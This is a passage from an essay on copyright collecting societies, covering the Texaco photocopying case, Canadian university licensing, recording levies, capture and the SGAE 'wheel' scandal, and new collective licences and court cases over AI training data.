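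The substitutes were good enough for bargaining, but broadcasters did not want to rely on them permanently. Within months of Mutual's return to ASCAP, nearly half of the songs it played most often were ASCAP's. An institution that wanted to refuse a dangerous user would be in a worse position than ASCAP was. A mediocre substitute cost ASCAP part of its income, but a user refused access to one AI model might still be able to do harm with a mediocre substitute, such as a model whose weights anyone can download.

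### Eight articles about catalysis

A chemist who needs a particular journal article cannot use an out-of-copyright work instead. If his employer doesn't want to pay for a licence to copy the article, its best hope is to show that copyright law doesn't require one.

The oil company Texaco employed between 400 and 500 research scientists. Instead of buying the Copyright Clearance Center's annual licence, it had agreed to report each photocopy to the Center and pay a price set by the publisher. Publishers thought that Texaco was reporting suspiciously few copies for a company with so many scientists, and six of them sued in 1985. Patry (1995), in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco, Inc*, explains that the publishers did not identify any infringed article in their complaint. They argued from the low count that Texaco must have infringed some of their articles, and the judge let the case proceed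 on that basis. Patry, who had represented the publishers early in the case, says that one of their aims was to push large companies towards the annual licence.

To avoid searching every scientist's files, the two sides agreed to choose one scientist at random. They drew Donald Chickering, a chemical engineer in Beacon, New York, and the publishers selected eight photocopied articles from the *Journal of Catalysis* in his files. By then Texaco had three subscriptions to the journal and circulated the copies among its staff. Chickering had wanted his own copies to keep for reference, but he never used five of the eight.

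American courts weigh four factors in deciding whether a use is fair: its purpose, the nature of the work, how much of the work the user took, and the effect on the work's market or value. The trial judge, Leval (1992), in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco Inc*, ruled for the publishers, and the appeals court agreed by two votes to one. Newman (1994), in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco Inc*, wrote for the majority that the decision covered systematic copying by an institution, not copying by a professor or an independent scientist for her own research, which might well be lawful. Only the nature of the work favoured Texaco, because the articles were mainly factual.

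On the fourth factor, the appeals court found only weak evidence that Texaco would have bought many more subscriptions or back issues if it had not copied the articles. But Texaco could have paid for its copies through the Copyright Clearance Center, and the court's finding of harm to the publishers' market depended on those lost fees.

In 1973, when there was no such body to pay, a court had reached the opposite result, holding that two federal medical libraries could photocopy journal articles for researchers without permission. One of them had filled 85,744 requests in 1970, about 930,000 pages, and the court feared that medical research would suffer if the copying stopped. By the time of Texaco's trial, a company could pay a fee and keep copying. Leval concluded that the practice had "ceased to be 'reasonable'" because the reasons that once justified it no longer existed.

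So the founding of a collecting society helped to narrow an exception to copyright. Copyright Clearance Center's *Creating Solutions* (2021) marks the 25th anniversary of the ruling and points out that the decision cited the Center's licence.

### Does the licence prove that users need it?

Judge Dennis Jacobs, who dissented, thought the majority's reasoning about the market was circular. The publishers lost a fee only if Texaco owed one, which it did only if its copying was not fair use. The court therefore could not use the lost fee to show that the copying was unfair without assuming the answer. If lost fees could be used this way, an owner might defeat almost any claim of fair use by offering to sell a licence. A newspaper could charge $50 for quoting a sentence in a hostile review, and then claim that every critic who quoted it without paying had cost it $50.

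The majority replied by limiting which lost fees count, saying that a court should consider only markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. Few authors license hostile reviews of their books, so a court would not count the fee a critic failed to pay. Companies, however, were already paying for photocopies. The Center had taken in some $27 million by the end of 1989 and had about 500 customers by January 1991.

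The weakness of this reply is that customers may have paid because they feared being sued rather than because they believed they owed the money. The Department of Justice's *Whether Government Reproduction of Copyrighted Materials is a Noninfringing "Fair Use"* (1999) addressed this problem when the Center was trying to sell licences to federal agencies. It warned that if agencies routinely paid for fair copying, the government might eventually find it harder to argue that such copying was fair. It suggested that any licence should cover only copying that would otherwise infringe. A cautious user who buys a licence to avoid a dispute can therefore help create the licensing market that defeats the next user's claim of fair use.

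The objection doesn't apply to one part of the ruling. One reason for allowing free copying in 1973 was that asking hundreds of publishers for permission would have been impractically slow. A collecting society removes that obstacle, whether or not anybody owes it money. This takes away one argument for letting researchers copy for free, though there may be other good reasons to let them. The same dispute has returned in lawsuits over whether AI companies may train models on copyrighted works without a licence.

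Canada's Supreme Court rejected the American approach in 2004, in a case about a law library's photocopying service. It held that the availability of a licence is irrelevant to whether copying counts as fair dealing, the Canadian counterpart of fair use. Otherwise, it reasoned, a copyright owner could extend her monopoly by offering a licence and citing a user's refusal to buy it as evidence of unfairness.

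### York University declines the tariff

Access Copyright is the collecting society for writers and publishers in Canada outside Quebec. Under its old licence, a university paid $3.38 a year for each full-time student, plus ten cents a page for coursepacks, the bound sets of readings that students buy. In 2010 the society asked the Copyright Board to approve a fee of $45 a student, with coursepacks included. A university with 40,000 full-time students would have paid $1.8 million a year instead of $135,200 plus the page charges.

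The Board set an interim tariff while it considered the request. York University in Toronto paid until the end of August 2011 and then stopped, as did many other universities. York wrote its own guidelines, which allowed staff to copy up to a tenth of a work, or a whole chapter or article, as fair dealing. The law became more favourable to York in 2012, when the Supreme Court took a generous view of teachers copying short excerpts for their pupils and Parliament added education to the purposes for which dealing can be fair.

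Access Copyright sued York in 2013 to collect the tariff. It won at trial in 2017, when the judge also found York's guidelines unfair, but an appeals court held in 2020 that the tariff was not mandatory. The Supreme Court unanimously agreed in *York University v. Access Copyright* on 30 July 2021. Justice Rosalie Abella wrote that a society could collect an approved royalty from users who had accepted its licence, but could not impose the licence on anyone else. Parliament had given the Board authority over prices to protect users from the societies' market power. On Access Copyright's reading, a university that made a single infringing copy could have owed the whole year's tariff.

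The ruling did not make York's copying legal. The court declined to decide whether the guidelines were fair, though it criticised the lower courts for considering fairness from the university's side and neglecting the students'. If York had infringed, the copyright owners could sue, but few publishers would find it worth suing over a copied chapter. Access Copyright could not sue, because its members had given it only non-exclusive rights.

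When a user does without a collective licence, the owners can sometimes sue it together. In 2014 Université Laval gave up its licence from Copibec, the Quebec collecting society, and Copibec brought a class action on behalf of the owners. Laval took a licence again and settled in 2018.

Access Copyright says that its payments to writers and publishers fell by more than three-quarters in the decade after 2012, and in 2023 it announced that it would have to shrink its operations. It and Canadian publishers say that the universities and schools kept copying hundreds of millions of pages a year but stopped paying. They say this made it hard to earn a living from educational books, and some firms left the market.

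Universities reply that they were paying for more material than ever, though not through Access Copyright. Their libraries spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year, much of it on digital subscriptions bought directly from publishers. These subscriptions often allow the copying that Access Copyright wanted to charge for a second time. Students also read online what they once bought in coursepacks. Similarly, Priest points out that the major record labels often license streaming services without a collecting society.

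Both accounts could be largely true. A library's payment to a large journal publisher does not pay a Canadian poet whose work a lecturer has scanned. The legal changes also coincided with the move to digital reading, so the fall in income does not show how much each contributed. Finding out would require knowing how many of the copied pages the universities had already paid for, and the two sides have never agreed on that.

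Either way, the fall shows how weak the society was once universities thought they could lawfully leave. Armstrong said of voluntary licensing that "users have to want to sign up for that license", which is close to the legal position in Canada.

### Taping at home

York's copying was visible because its guidelines were public and its staff posted readings where hundreds of students could see them. By contrast, when tape recorders became popular in Germany in the 1950s, GEMA had no practical way of knowing who was recording its members' music at home. A court agreed in 1955 that home taping required permission. GEMA then wanted tape recorder sellers to collect buyers' identity-card details and pass them on. The Federal Court of Justice refused to require this in 1964, partly because GEMA could have used the names only by prying into people's homes.

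The German copyright law of 1965 allowed people to record for private use and made the manufacturers of tape recorders pay instead. Many countries now have such a levy on recording devices, blank media or both. Gervais and Finlay explain that companies selling blank CDs, or phones with storage, are charged because they benefit when their customers copy music. The manufacturer or importer pays when it makes or sells the product, and collecting societies divide the money among composers, publishers and record labels. Collecting from manufacturers is easier than collecting from people with tape recorders, because there are far fewer manufacturers and they cannot hide what they sell.

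The levy is a poor measure of copying. Canada charges 29 cents on each blank CD, so someone who buys 100 pays $29 whether she fills them with pirated albums or family photographs. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that countries could not charge the levy indiscriminately, including on discs that businesses plainly bought for purposes other than private copying. But the more exemptions a country allows, the more it has to find out who is buying and why, which is what the levy was meant to avoid.

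In return for the money, owners give up any say over the copying. The American version, the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, put royalties on digital audio recorders and their blank media, and barred lawsuits against consumers who used them to copy music for themselves. It kept one control by requiring the recorders to contain a system that prevented people from making copies of copies. Seven years later, a court held that the Act did not cover an early portable MP3 player, which took its music from a computer's hard drive. People moved to computers and MP3 players, which were subject to neither the royalty nor the copying control.

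Canada's levy had the same problem. It raised about $38 million in 2004 but less than $3 million in 2016, because people who still copied music had stopped buying blank CDs to do it. The levy had worked only while private copying required a product that a company made and sold.

Levies are a reasonable way to solve a payment problem, but they would not keep something away from dangerous people, since any buyer who pays the 29 cents gets the disc, whatever they mean to do with it. A collecting society can pool rights and send out bills, but users need its licence only if owners can enforce their legal rights at a bearable cost, or if there is no adequate substitute for what it licenses. Where neither condition holds, a user who has been refused a licence can go ahead anyway.

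## Capture by members, managers and large users

Anyone who can influence a collecting society's rules for dividing money can profit from them. A society needs such a rule for the money from a levy on blank discs, because the levy doesn't show whose music people copied. Even a society with a perfect log of broadcasts must decide whether a minute of music at four in the morning should earn as much as a minute at nine in the evening.

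Capture means steering an institution towards the interests of some members, its managers or the firms it deals with. Large members can vote themselves a bigger share of the money. Managers can spend it on themselves or give contracts to their friends. A large licensee can get a discount denied to its competitors, or find a way to recover part of its fee. Unequal payments alone don't prove capture, because popular songs ought to earn more than unpopular ones and big customers often get discounts in ordinary markets.

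### Votes and earnings

Suppose a society has 10,000 members and distributes half of its money to the 100 highest-earning members. Those 100 have 1 per cent of the votes if each member has one vote, but 50 per cent if votes are proportional to earnings. With 50 per cent, they need only a few allies to rewrite the distribution rules in their own favour.

If each member has one vote instead, the other 9,900 members could vote to divide the money equally, which would cut the top members' average income from €50,000 to €1,000. The top members would probably leave, taking with them the songs that users most want.

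Societies therefore compromise. Germany's GEMA gives full voting rights only to members who have earned enough over several years, and the rest elect delegates. Kretschmer's *Access and Reward in the Information Society* describes a further safeguard in music societies, where authors and publishers must both agree to any change in the rules on membership or distribution. When he wrote, GEMA gave authors 70 per cent of performing royalties and publishers 30 per cent, while Britain's Performing Right Society split them equally. He thinks songwriters get more this way than they would by negotiating individually in a competitive market.

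A mutual veto protects the weaker group, but it can also preserve a division of the money that has no basis in law.

### The publishers' half

In 2004 Reprobel, which collects levies on copying equipment in Belgium, asked Hewlett-Packard for €49.20 on each multifunction printer it sold. Belgian law gave publishers half the proceeds. Hewlett-Packard disputed the levy, and in November 2015 the European Court of Justice ruled that Belgium could not give publishers part of the authors' compensation without requiring publishers to let authors benefit from it, at least indirectly. The court reasoned that under EU law the levy was meant to compensate holders of the reproduction right, who include authors but not publishers.

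Belgian publishers received their half by statute, so they had no need to capture Reprobel. In Germany, VG Wort, a society that represents both writers and publishers, made the rule itself. It paid publishers up to half of the money from copying, under a plan that representatives of both groups had approved. Martin Vogel, a writer of academic works, sued. In April 2016 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that VG Wort held the money for the people whose rights it managed, and could pay publishers only where authors had validly transferred their claims to the publishers. VG Wort then had to recover several years of payments from publishers.

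The publishers had benefited from a rule they helped approve, which looks like capture. But authors' representatives had approved it too, and publishers could reasonably say that photocopying reduced their sales.

Legislators soon restored much of what the publishers had lost. Belgium gave them their own right to payment for copying on paper. Germany changed its law in December 2016 so that authors could agree, after publication, to share their money with publishers. A 2019 EU directive then allowed countries to give publishers a share whenever an author had transferred or licensed rights to them. Germany adopted this in 2021, but reserved at least two-thirds for authors unless the society decides otherwise. If an academic article earned €90, the author would now get at least €60 by default, compared with €45 under an equal split.

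### The raid on SGAE

SGAE, the Spanish society of authors and publishers, dates from 1899 and had about 120,000 creators as members in 2022. On 1 July 2011, less than a day after its board elections, civil guards raided its Madrid headquarters. Letai (2011), in *SGAE-gate. Spanish Collecting Society Facing Corruption*, reported that the guards were looking for evidence of a large corruption scheme. The allegations involved four executives, including Eduardo "Teddy" Bautista, the board's longtime chair.

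Prosecutors accused Bautista and others of diverting the society's funds and sought sentences of two to twelve and a half years. The National High Court acquitted him and nine other defendants, according to Iberian Lawyer's *Auren secures acquittal for part of the defendants*. The case is probably the best-known example of alleged capture by a society's managers.

Managers can also take advantage of a society legally, by letting its costs grow. Kretschmer thinks that societies sheltered from competition tend to become self-serving bureaucracies. In 1999 the Performing Right Society kept 24.5 per cent of what it collected from pubs, shops, concerts and similar users to cover its costs, and 14.6 per cent of what it collected from broadcasters. He points out that people consider 5 per cent high for health insurance, which is also complicated to run. But health insurers don't have to find pubs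 that play music without a licence. Showing that managers wasted money would require comparing societies that do the same work.

### Music at four in the morning

A more elaborate scheme at SGAE involved composers and television companies. Spaniards call it *la rueda*, "the wheel". CNMC's *Acuerdo de no incoación y archivo de las actuaciones* (2023), a decision by Spain's competition authority, sets out SGAE's account of the broadcasters' part in it. Together with press reports, it suggests that the wheel worked like this:

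1. A composer made small changes to an existing piece and registered it with SGAE as a new work.
2. The television company's own publishing business became the publisher.
3. The channel played the piece in the small hours, when hardly anyone was watching, or so quietly that viewers could barely hear it.
4. SGAE counted the broadcasts and paid royalties on them out of the channel's licence fees.
5. The composer and the channel's publishing business shared the royalties.

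Suppose a channel pays SGAE €10 million a year and half of it goes to music played at night. If all the night music comes from the wheel, and composers and publishers share equally, the channel's publishing business gets €2.5 million back and the composers who take part get another €2.5 million. That leaves €5 million for everyone whose music viewers actually heard.

The channel really did play the music, just as Michael Smith's bots really did stream his songs, so an accurate count of broadcasts would not have exposed the scheme. SGAE also gave members more votes as their earnings rose, so composers in the wheel could use their night-time royalties to gain influence over the rules that produced them.

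In June 2017 police searched the offices of SGAE and several regional television stations. El Plural's *18 detenido en la 'Operación Rueda' contra la SGAE* reported eighteen arrests. In February 2020 a judge extended the inquiry to fourteen television companies, including the public broadcaster RTVE and the two largest private groups, Mediaset and Atresmedia. Del Valle (2020), in *Spain*, put the possible fraud at €100 million over five years, a figure that came from an investigation, not a conviction. SGAE was in a dispute with Mediaset and Atresmedia over unpaid fees when it described their methods to the competition authority.

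SGAE came under pressure from publishers and lawmakers. In mid-2018 the three major music publishers and peermusic asked to withdraw their songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spanish authors’ society SGAE re-admitted to CISAC following reforms*. A Spanish law of March 2019 limited payments for music with no significant audience to 20 per cent of what each broadcaster paid. Under that limit, night music in the example above could earn at most €2 million, so the channel would get back no more than €1 million.

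CISAC, the societies' international confederation, expelled SGAE in May 2019 for breaking CISAC rules, treating rights holders unequally and distributing royalties irregularly. It readmitted SGAE in March 2021, after SGAE had held new board elections, adopted a code on conflicts of interest and applied the 20 per cent limit (CISAC 2021). SGAE was also working on a way to deal with inaudible music in usage reports. CISAC had worked on these reforms for more than three years, so it had some interest in declaring them a success.

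Undoing the wheel also caused disputes. SGAE applied the limit to music broadcast between two and seven in the morning, and Mediaset and Atresmedia responded by deducting what they thought their publishing businesses should have earned. In January 2021 a Madrid court ordered Mediaset to pay €21.8 million, though it had already paid all but about €4.9 million of this on account, according to SGAE. The two broadcasters won another case, in which a court annulled SGAE's distribution of television money in December 2018. Iberian Lawyer's *Miguel Angel Ramos advised ATRESMEDIA and Mediaset España on a landmark case* reports that SGAE had to recalculate payments of more than €10 million to over 40,000 people.

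### Discounts for the largest broadcasters

SGAE had already given Mediaset and Atresmedia a 15 per cent discount each in 2012, which small channels did not get. In return, their publishing businesses could recover no more than a third of what the broadcasters paid SGAE.

The competition authority alleged that SGAE's discounts were opaque and discriminated between broadcasters without good reason. It also objected to discounts that depended on broadcasters limiting their use of music from their own publishers. According to the CNMC, complainants had earlier alleged that SGAE's contracts with some broadcasters unfairly favoured certain works. SGAE settled the discount case in 2015 by promising to offer the same terms to all comparable broadcasters and to remove the limit on what their publishers could earn.

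This settlement probably had the unfortunate side effect of leaving other composers' money less protected. The one-third limit discriminated between broadcasters, but it had also restricted how much a broadcaster could recover through the wheel. SGAE gave up that limit four years before the new law imposed another.

It is not clear that the broadcasters had captured SGAE. When SGAE complained in 2020 that the two groups were working together to force down its prices, the CNMC found too little evidence to open a case. It considered SGAE a *de facto* monopoly over which the broadcasters had no special bargaining power. The CNMC (2024) later fined SGAE €6.4 million for designing its tariffs so that all radio companies and most television companies had to pay something like a flat fee. Such tariffs are hard to reconcile with a society controlled by its customers. SGAE may have given the 2012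 discounts just to reach a deal with two important customers.

There is even less evidence on advances. A streaming service may pay a large sum before anyone plays the music, and a society that has already spent the money may be reluctant to challenge the service later. If plays earn less than the advance, someone must also decide who gets the difference. In the best-known example, which involves a record label rather than a collecting society, a leaked 2011 contract showed that Spotify had agreed to pay Sony Music up to $42.5 million in advances over three years. Confidentiality clauses usually hide such terms from songwriters, so the lack of public cases does not show that advances are harmless.

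Large licensees also know more than the society about what people play. A streaming company keeps the logs, so it can calculate how a proposed tariff would affect its bill before the society can. This gives it an advantage in negotiations even if it reports every play honestly.

### Subsidies between members

Some transfers of money that resemble capture may be deliberate. Kretschmer explains that large rights holders, whose works are easier to monitor, in effect subsidise small ones. Many European societies also pay more for works they consider skilful or culturally important. CISAC's guidelines let a society put up to 10 per cent of its licence fees into social and cultural funds, which can pay for such things as pensions, prizes and grants for new composers.

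Schovsbo distinguishes an economic argument for collective management from a cultural one. On the economic argument, a society exists to reduce the cost of licensing, so it should pay members what their works earned and keep as little as possible. On the cultural argument, a society is more like a trade union. Its members may want to protect young or unpopular authors, and a successful composer may support this because she was once unpopular herself or because a larger society bargains better.

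Members can reasonably choose to share their money in this way if they know what they are giving up and have a real vote on it. They may not know, because Kretschmer says that societies treated their distribution decisions as internal matters and did not publicise them. Where votes depend on earnings, some members may also lack a real vote, although the members with the most votes are often the ones who pay the subsidy. The same deduction is harder to defend if it pays for an expensive headquarters.

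### The 2014 directive

The European Union's 2014 directive on collective management, which countries had to put into national law by April 2016, is meant to give members this information and this vote. A society's general assembly must meet at least once a year and decide how the society distributes money and what it may deduct. Countries can let societies restrict votes based on members' earnings or length of membership, but only if the restrictions are fair and proportionate. Managers must declare conflicts of interest every year. Each society must publish an annual report that includes audited financial information and its social and cultural deductions. It must also license users on objective and non-discriminatory terms.

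Members may also withdraw some or all of their rights on no more than six months' notice, and may choose any society in the EU. National authorities check that societies comply.

There is little evidence on whether this has reduced capture. The SGAE scandal is a poor test, because Spain finished adopting the directive only in 2019. Hviid and colleagues tested the effects of competition shortly before the directive took effect. In their test, a researcher with legal training but no background in copyright licensing tried to find out what licences a broadcaster and a streaming service would need in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. The researcher found that the broadcaster could license songs from around the world through one society in each country, but found no comparable licence for the streaming service for Europe. The licence from SACEM, the French society, covered only France, Luxembourg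 and Monaco, where it was already the main society.

They concluded that competition had not worked for music streaming. They also saw little reason to expect the directive to change much, because they thought the major societies already met its requirements. But their test covered customers seeking a licence, and members might still have gained from being able to move to another society.

Supervisors and auditors have a mixed record. The German patent office supervised VG Wort for decades while the society paid publishers, and the payments stopped only after one author sued. An auditor can check that a society paid for each broadcast according to its rules, but payments for music played at four in the morning would pass that check if the rules allowed them. Auditors would also have to look for unusual patterns, such as a composer who earns large sums from programmes that almost nobody watches.

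The right to leave is also difficult to enforce. In May 2019 the Spanish competition authority fined SGAE €2.9 million after rival societies complained that it made members hand over either all their rights or none. The National High Court annulled the fine because it thought SGAE had lost its dominance of the market for audiovisual works by 2018. In *El Supremo anula la sentencia que dejó sin sanción a la SGAE*, Santos (2026) reported in October that the Supreme Court had overturned this judgment and sent the case back. The news came from Unison, a private competitor of SGAE that had brought one of the appeals. More than seven years after the fine, the courts have not settled whether SGAE must pay it.

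Members who can leave have more influence in a society, but this helps large members most. A society may lose little when an obscure songwriter leaves, but it might change its rules to keep a major publisher. ASCAP made such a change in 2011, and a judge later found that two large publishers had coordinated with it in the dispute with Pandora.

### More societies, more licences

Songwriters in the United States have more societies to choose from than those in most countries. In September 2024 three members of Congress asked the US Copyright Office whether the growing number of societies was raising costs for businesses that play music, and whether lesser-known songwriters and small publishers were getting a fair share. The inquiry drew more than 5,000 comments, but about 4,600 were nearly identical letters from ASCAP songwriters, so the number of comments on each side is weak evidence of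 who was right. The Copyright Office summarised the comments but made no findings.

Songwriters, publishers and societies mostly welcomed the competition, which they said led to better service and faster payment. Users complained about the cost. The American Hotel & Lodging Association said existing societies do not admit that their licences lose value when a new society appears. Suppose three societies charge a hotel $10,000 in total, and a tenth of their songs move to a fourth society that charges $1,000. The hotel's total bill should stay at $10,000, but it rises to $11,000 for the same music if the first three keep their prices.

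ASCAP replied that costs had naturally risen because the societies' repertoires had grown. New songs may well justify higher fees, but they don't explain an increase when existing songs move from one society to another. The National Association of Broadcasters said these moves were the main reason radio stations were paying more. The First Church of Christ, Scientist, complained of confusion but said the additional societies had not yet increased what it paid. The inquiry therefore provides a plausible explanation for higher costs but no reliable measure of them.

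The explanation resembles Cournot's example of copper and zinc, because a new society adds a fee while users still need licences from the others. Competition for songwriters can also raise prices, because a society that charges users more can offer its members more. Users also told the Copyright Office that a licence from every society would still not cover songwriters who belong to none.

Better information would help with some of this. GMR and SESAC agreed in September 2025 to add their songs to Songview, a database ASCAP and BMI built to show who owns which share of a song. Users had complained that it was incomplete and carried a disclaimer about its reliability. Twenty-seven states also have laws on how societies deal with users, and many of these laws require clear contract terms. Neither measure reduces the number of licences a station needs.

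Competition between licensing bodies could cause a more serious problem when their purpose is to keep AI from dangerous users. A radio station needs a licence from every society whose songs it plays, but an AI developer might need approval from only one of several bodies that control access to chips. Developers would then have a reason to choose the most lenient body, and a strict body funded by fees would lose income each time it refused someone. A single body would avoid this, but its largest members might well be the largest AI developers. If votes depended on how much computing power each member owned or paid for, these developers could use safety rules to shut out smaller rivals while approving their own projects.

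## Collective licences for AI training data

Several collecting societies now sell or plan licences for AI training, so training data offers the most direct test of how well their methods carry over to AI. The licences are new and have few known customers, and courts disagree about whether developers need them. ASCAP faced a similar uncertainty with New York's restaurants before *Herbert v. Shanley*.

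### Licences on offer

In September 2025 the Swedish music society STIM announced what it called the world's first collective AI licence for music, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*. The licence lets a company train a music generator on songs whose writers have opted in. The company pays an upfront fee and then a share of its revenue, and it must use software designed to trace outputs back to the licensed songs. STIM named one customer at the launch, the Stockholm start-up Songfox.

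A year earlier, Germany's GEMA had published a price of 30 per cent of net revenue for companies that run music generators. One company it had in mind was Suno, an American firm whose software produces songs from written requests. Suno charges $10 a month for up to 500 songs, according to a judgment of the Munich Regional Court, LG München I (2026). If the whole $10 counted as net revenue, a subscriber who used the full allowance would bring in $3 a month for GEMA's members, or 0.6 cents a song.

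The collecting societies for books and journals began AI licensing with their existing customers. In 2024 the Copyright Clearance Center added AI uses to the annual licence it sells to companies, so that an employee could, for example, put a licensed article into her firm's internal AI system. In the same year, VG Wort's members widened its mandate so that it could license similar uses inside German companies. These licences closely resemble the photocopying licence, and they don't allow an AI company to train a model for the public. The Center's annual fee depends mainly on a company's size and industry, so the AI uses have no visible price of their own.

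In 2025 the Center announced a separate licence for training AI systems that outsiders will use. Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), which licenses copying from books, journals and magazines, also announced a Generative AI Training Licence that year. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) still describes the British scheme as under development. In their 2025 responses to a questionnaire, EU member states reported that collecting societies rarely licensed works for AI training.

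Wolters Kluwer doubts that voluntary licences can grow large enough. They cover only owners who have heard of them and choose to join, and small creators often lack the time to do so. Owners who have not joined can still sue a developer that buys the licence. The largest AI companies can also bypass the societies and deal directly with large publishers. A British Film Institute study counted more than 79 such agreements between March 2023 and February 2025.

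Those direct deals are also the best argument for a collective licence, because a start-up can't afford them. If each agreement took $200,000 of lawyers' time, 79 of them would cost $15.8 million before any licence fees. Under a blanket licence priced as a share of revenue, a start-up would get the same catalogue as Google and pay almost nothing until it had customers. A large minimum fee would remove this advantage. Gervais and Finlay advise societies to widen their mandates now, which would help with the gaps, but only among owners who already belong to a society.

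### Six songs in Munich

GEMA has published a price and has also gone to court. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI's language models had unlawfully used song lyrics by nine German authors, according to Aera's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* (2026). Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) reports that the ruling is under appeal.

GEMA's second case, against Suno, concerned the music of six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". Suno had trained its model in the United States on millions of complete recordings. It had copied the six songs from YouTube by getting around the site's protection against downloading.

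To show that the model had retained the songs, people working for GEMA entered the original lyrics, the title and a musical style such as "Disco, late 70s". They gave no instructions about melody or harmony, yet some of the results closely resembled the originals. They entered the same request four times for "Mambo No. 5" and 176 times for the German hit "Atemlos durch die Nacht". GEMA told the court that it had picked the outputs that showed the infringement most strikingly. These outputs are good evidence that the model could reproduce the songs, but they reveal little about how often ordinary users would hear them.

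On 31 July 2026 the court largely found for GEMA. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026), it found that two versions of the model contained the songs in a form that Suno's software could reproduce, which made the stored model an unlawful copy in Germany. It held Suno responsible for the outputs because users' simple requests had not determined the melodies. It also found that the EU's exception for text and data mining did not help Suno. That exception lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for computer analysis, unless the owner has reserved the right.

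The court applied American law to the training because the copying had taken place in the United States, and found that all four fair-use factors went against Suno. It distinguished two American decisions in favour of AI developers, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. According to JUVE Patent, it did so because the models in those cases had not reproduced the original works for users.

GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* reports that the Munich court confirmed a duty under American law to obtain licences from GEMA. This claim goes further than the court's reasoning supports. Suno lost largely because its outputs resembled the songs, so the developer of a model that never reproduced its training data might fare better. American courts also do not have to follow the Munich court's reading of fair use. The judgment is not final, and Suno is considering an appeal.

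The case also shows that giving a society the necessary rights takes a lot of work. Between September 2024 and October 2025, GEMA had most of the songwriters or their heirs sign extra agreements that expressly transferred AI rights, "to avoid any legal uncertainty". One co-writer of "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young" did not sign. The court banned the use of all six songs, but its orders on damages and on disclosing revenue cover only four, apparently excluding those two. A blanket licence for AI would need a similar check for every song in the repertoire, unless a law made the checks unnecessary.

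### The American rulings

American law has no exception for AI training, so courts decide each dispute under fair use. In *Bartz*, a federal judge held in 2025 that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, but building a permanent library of pirated ones was not. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, another judge rejected the fair use defence of a company that had used a rival's legal material to train a competing research tool, and recognised a market for licensing training data. The US Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that training is not automatically fair use and that courts must weigh all four factors in each case. Kochetkov considers the doctrine unsettled and says results depend on where the data came from, how close the model is to the copyright owner's market and what kind of system it is.

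As in *Texaco*, each licence sold could weaken the next company's fair-use defence, so the societies gain even from early customers who pay very little.

The *Bartz* case ended on 20 July 2026 with a court-approved settlement of about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books, a total of about $1.45 billion. The $3,000 figure reflects liability for piracy more than the price of a licence, because the settlement followed a ruling against pirated copies, and the same judge had allowed training on purchased ones.

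European law is also unsettled. In April 2026 the European IP Helpdesk (2026) described a hearing at the EU's highest court in *Like Company v. Google*, a case about whether training a language model is an act of reproduction and whether the text and data mining exception covers it. An adviser to the court was due to give an opinion on 3 September, with the judgment to follow.

### What legislators have proposed

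Spain was the first EU country to try an extended collective licence for generative AI, which would close the gaps in a voluntary catalogue. It published a draft decree in November 2024 and withdrew it two months later, after authors' organisations objected strongly.

In December 2025 an Indian government committee published a working paper proposing a mandatory licence for training AI on any work that a developer had lawfully accessed. Copyright owners would not be able to withhold their works, and a central non-profit body would collect a share of developers' revenue at rates set by a government-appointed committee. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry association, dissented and wanted an exception for text and data mining. At that point the proposal was open for public comment and had not become a bill.

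The European Parliament was more cautious in a resolution of 10 March 2026. It asked the European Commission to encourage voluntary collective licences, industry by industry, and to make developers disclose fully what they train on. Courts would presume that a developer that failed to do this had infringed copyright, unless it proved otherwise. The Parliament also wanted the EU's intellectual property office to manage copyright owners' opt-outs. The resolution does not bind the Commission, but if the presumption became law, it would move the burden of proof to developers, who have the records of what they trained on.

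The German government has proposed charging AI providers for what their models produce. According to tagesschau's *Bundesregierung will KI-Anbieter zur Kasse bitten* (2026), providers would pay when their models generate content that competes with human works. Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten*, describes this as a new claim to payment against the providers of generative AI. The proposal is part of the government's response to a Commission consultation. The press reported on the response on 27 November 2026, before it was published.

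*Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the fullest account of the German government's proposal to require payment for generating AI content inside the EU. Collecting societies would distribute the money to owners who had released their works for training without charge. Owners who objected to training would get nothing from the pool but could negotiate their own licences. The German justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, explained the reasoning on 9 November. An owner who sues over training must show that the developer used her work, which she can usually do only if the work is recognisable in an output. If the training took place in America, a German court may also have to apply American law, as one did to Suno. Charging for generation inside the EU would avoid both problems.

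Some scholars had asked for much the same thing. Drexl (2025), of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, argued that creators should be paid for every use of AI, not only when an output copies a work. He proposed that the law of the country where the provider sells its service should govern this payment. He also warned that licensing exclusive rights does not guarantee creators a fair share, partly because publishers and other companies in the creative industries increasingly use AI themselves.

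The societies had also been promoting the idea. A managing director of VG Wort, speaking for himself, outlined a payment for AI output in November 2025, and GEMA told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that any payment model should include outputs. The societies would deduct their costs from these payments. Cornelißen found no proof that the government took the idea from them.

It is still unclear which outputs compete with human works. An advertising text probably does, but nobody knows whether computer code does. The government itself warned that new rules could make AI models more expensive or less available. Fourteen EU countries have joined a German initiative urging the Commission to act quickly. For the second quarter of 2027, the Commission plans a package of legislation touching on copyright.

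| Scheme | What the developer pays for | Can an owner refuse? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| STIM's licence | Training, then a share of revenue | Yes, by not taking part | On offer since 2025 |
| Spain's draft decree | A licence negotiated with a society | Yes, by opting out | Withdrawn |
| India's working paper | A share of revenue after training | No | Published for comment in December 2025 |
| Germany's proposal | Generating competing content in the EU | Yes, by giving up the payment | Consultation response |

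### Nine dollars for a book

Even if every developer paid, the money might not amount to much for each author. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers have trained large models on 15 trillion tokens or more. Suppose all developers together paid $1 billion and a society divided it equally among 15 trillion tokens:

$1,000,000,000 ÷ 15,000,000,000,000 = $0.0000667 a token

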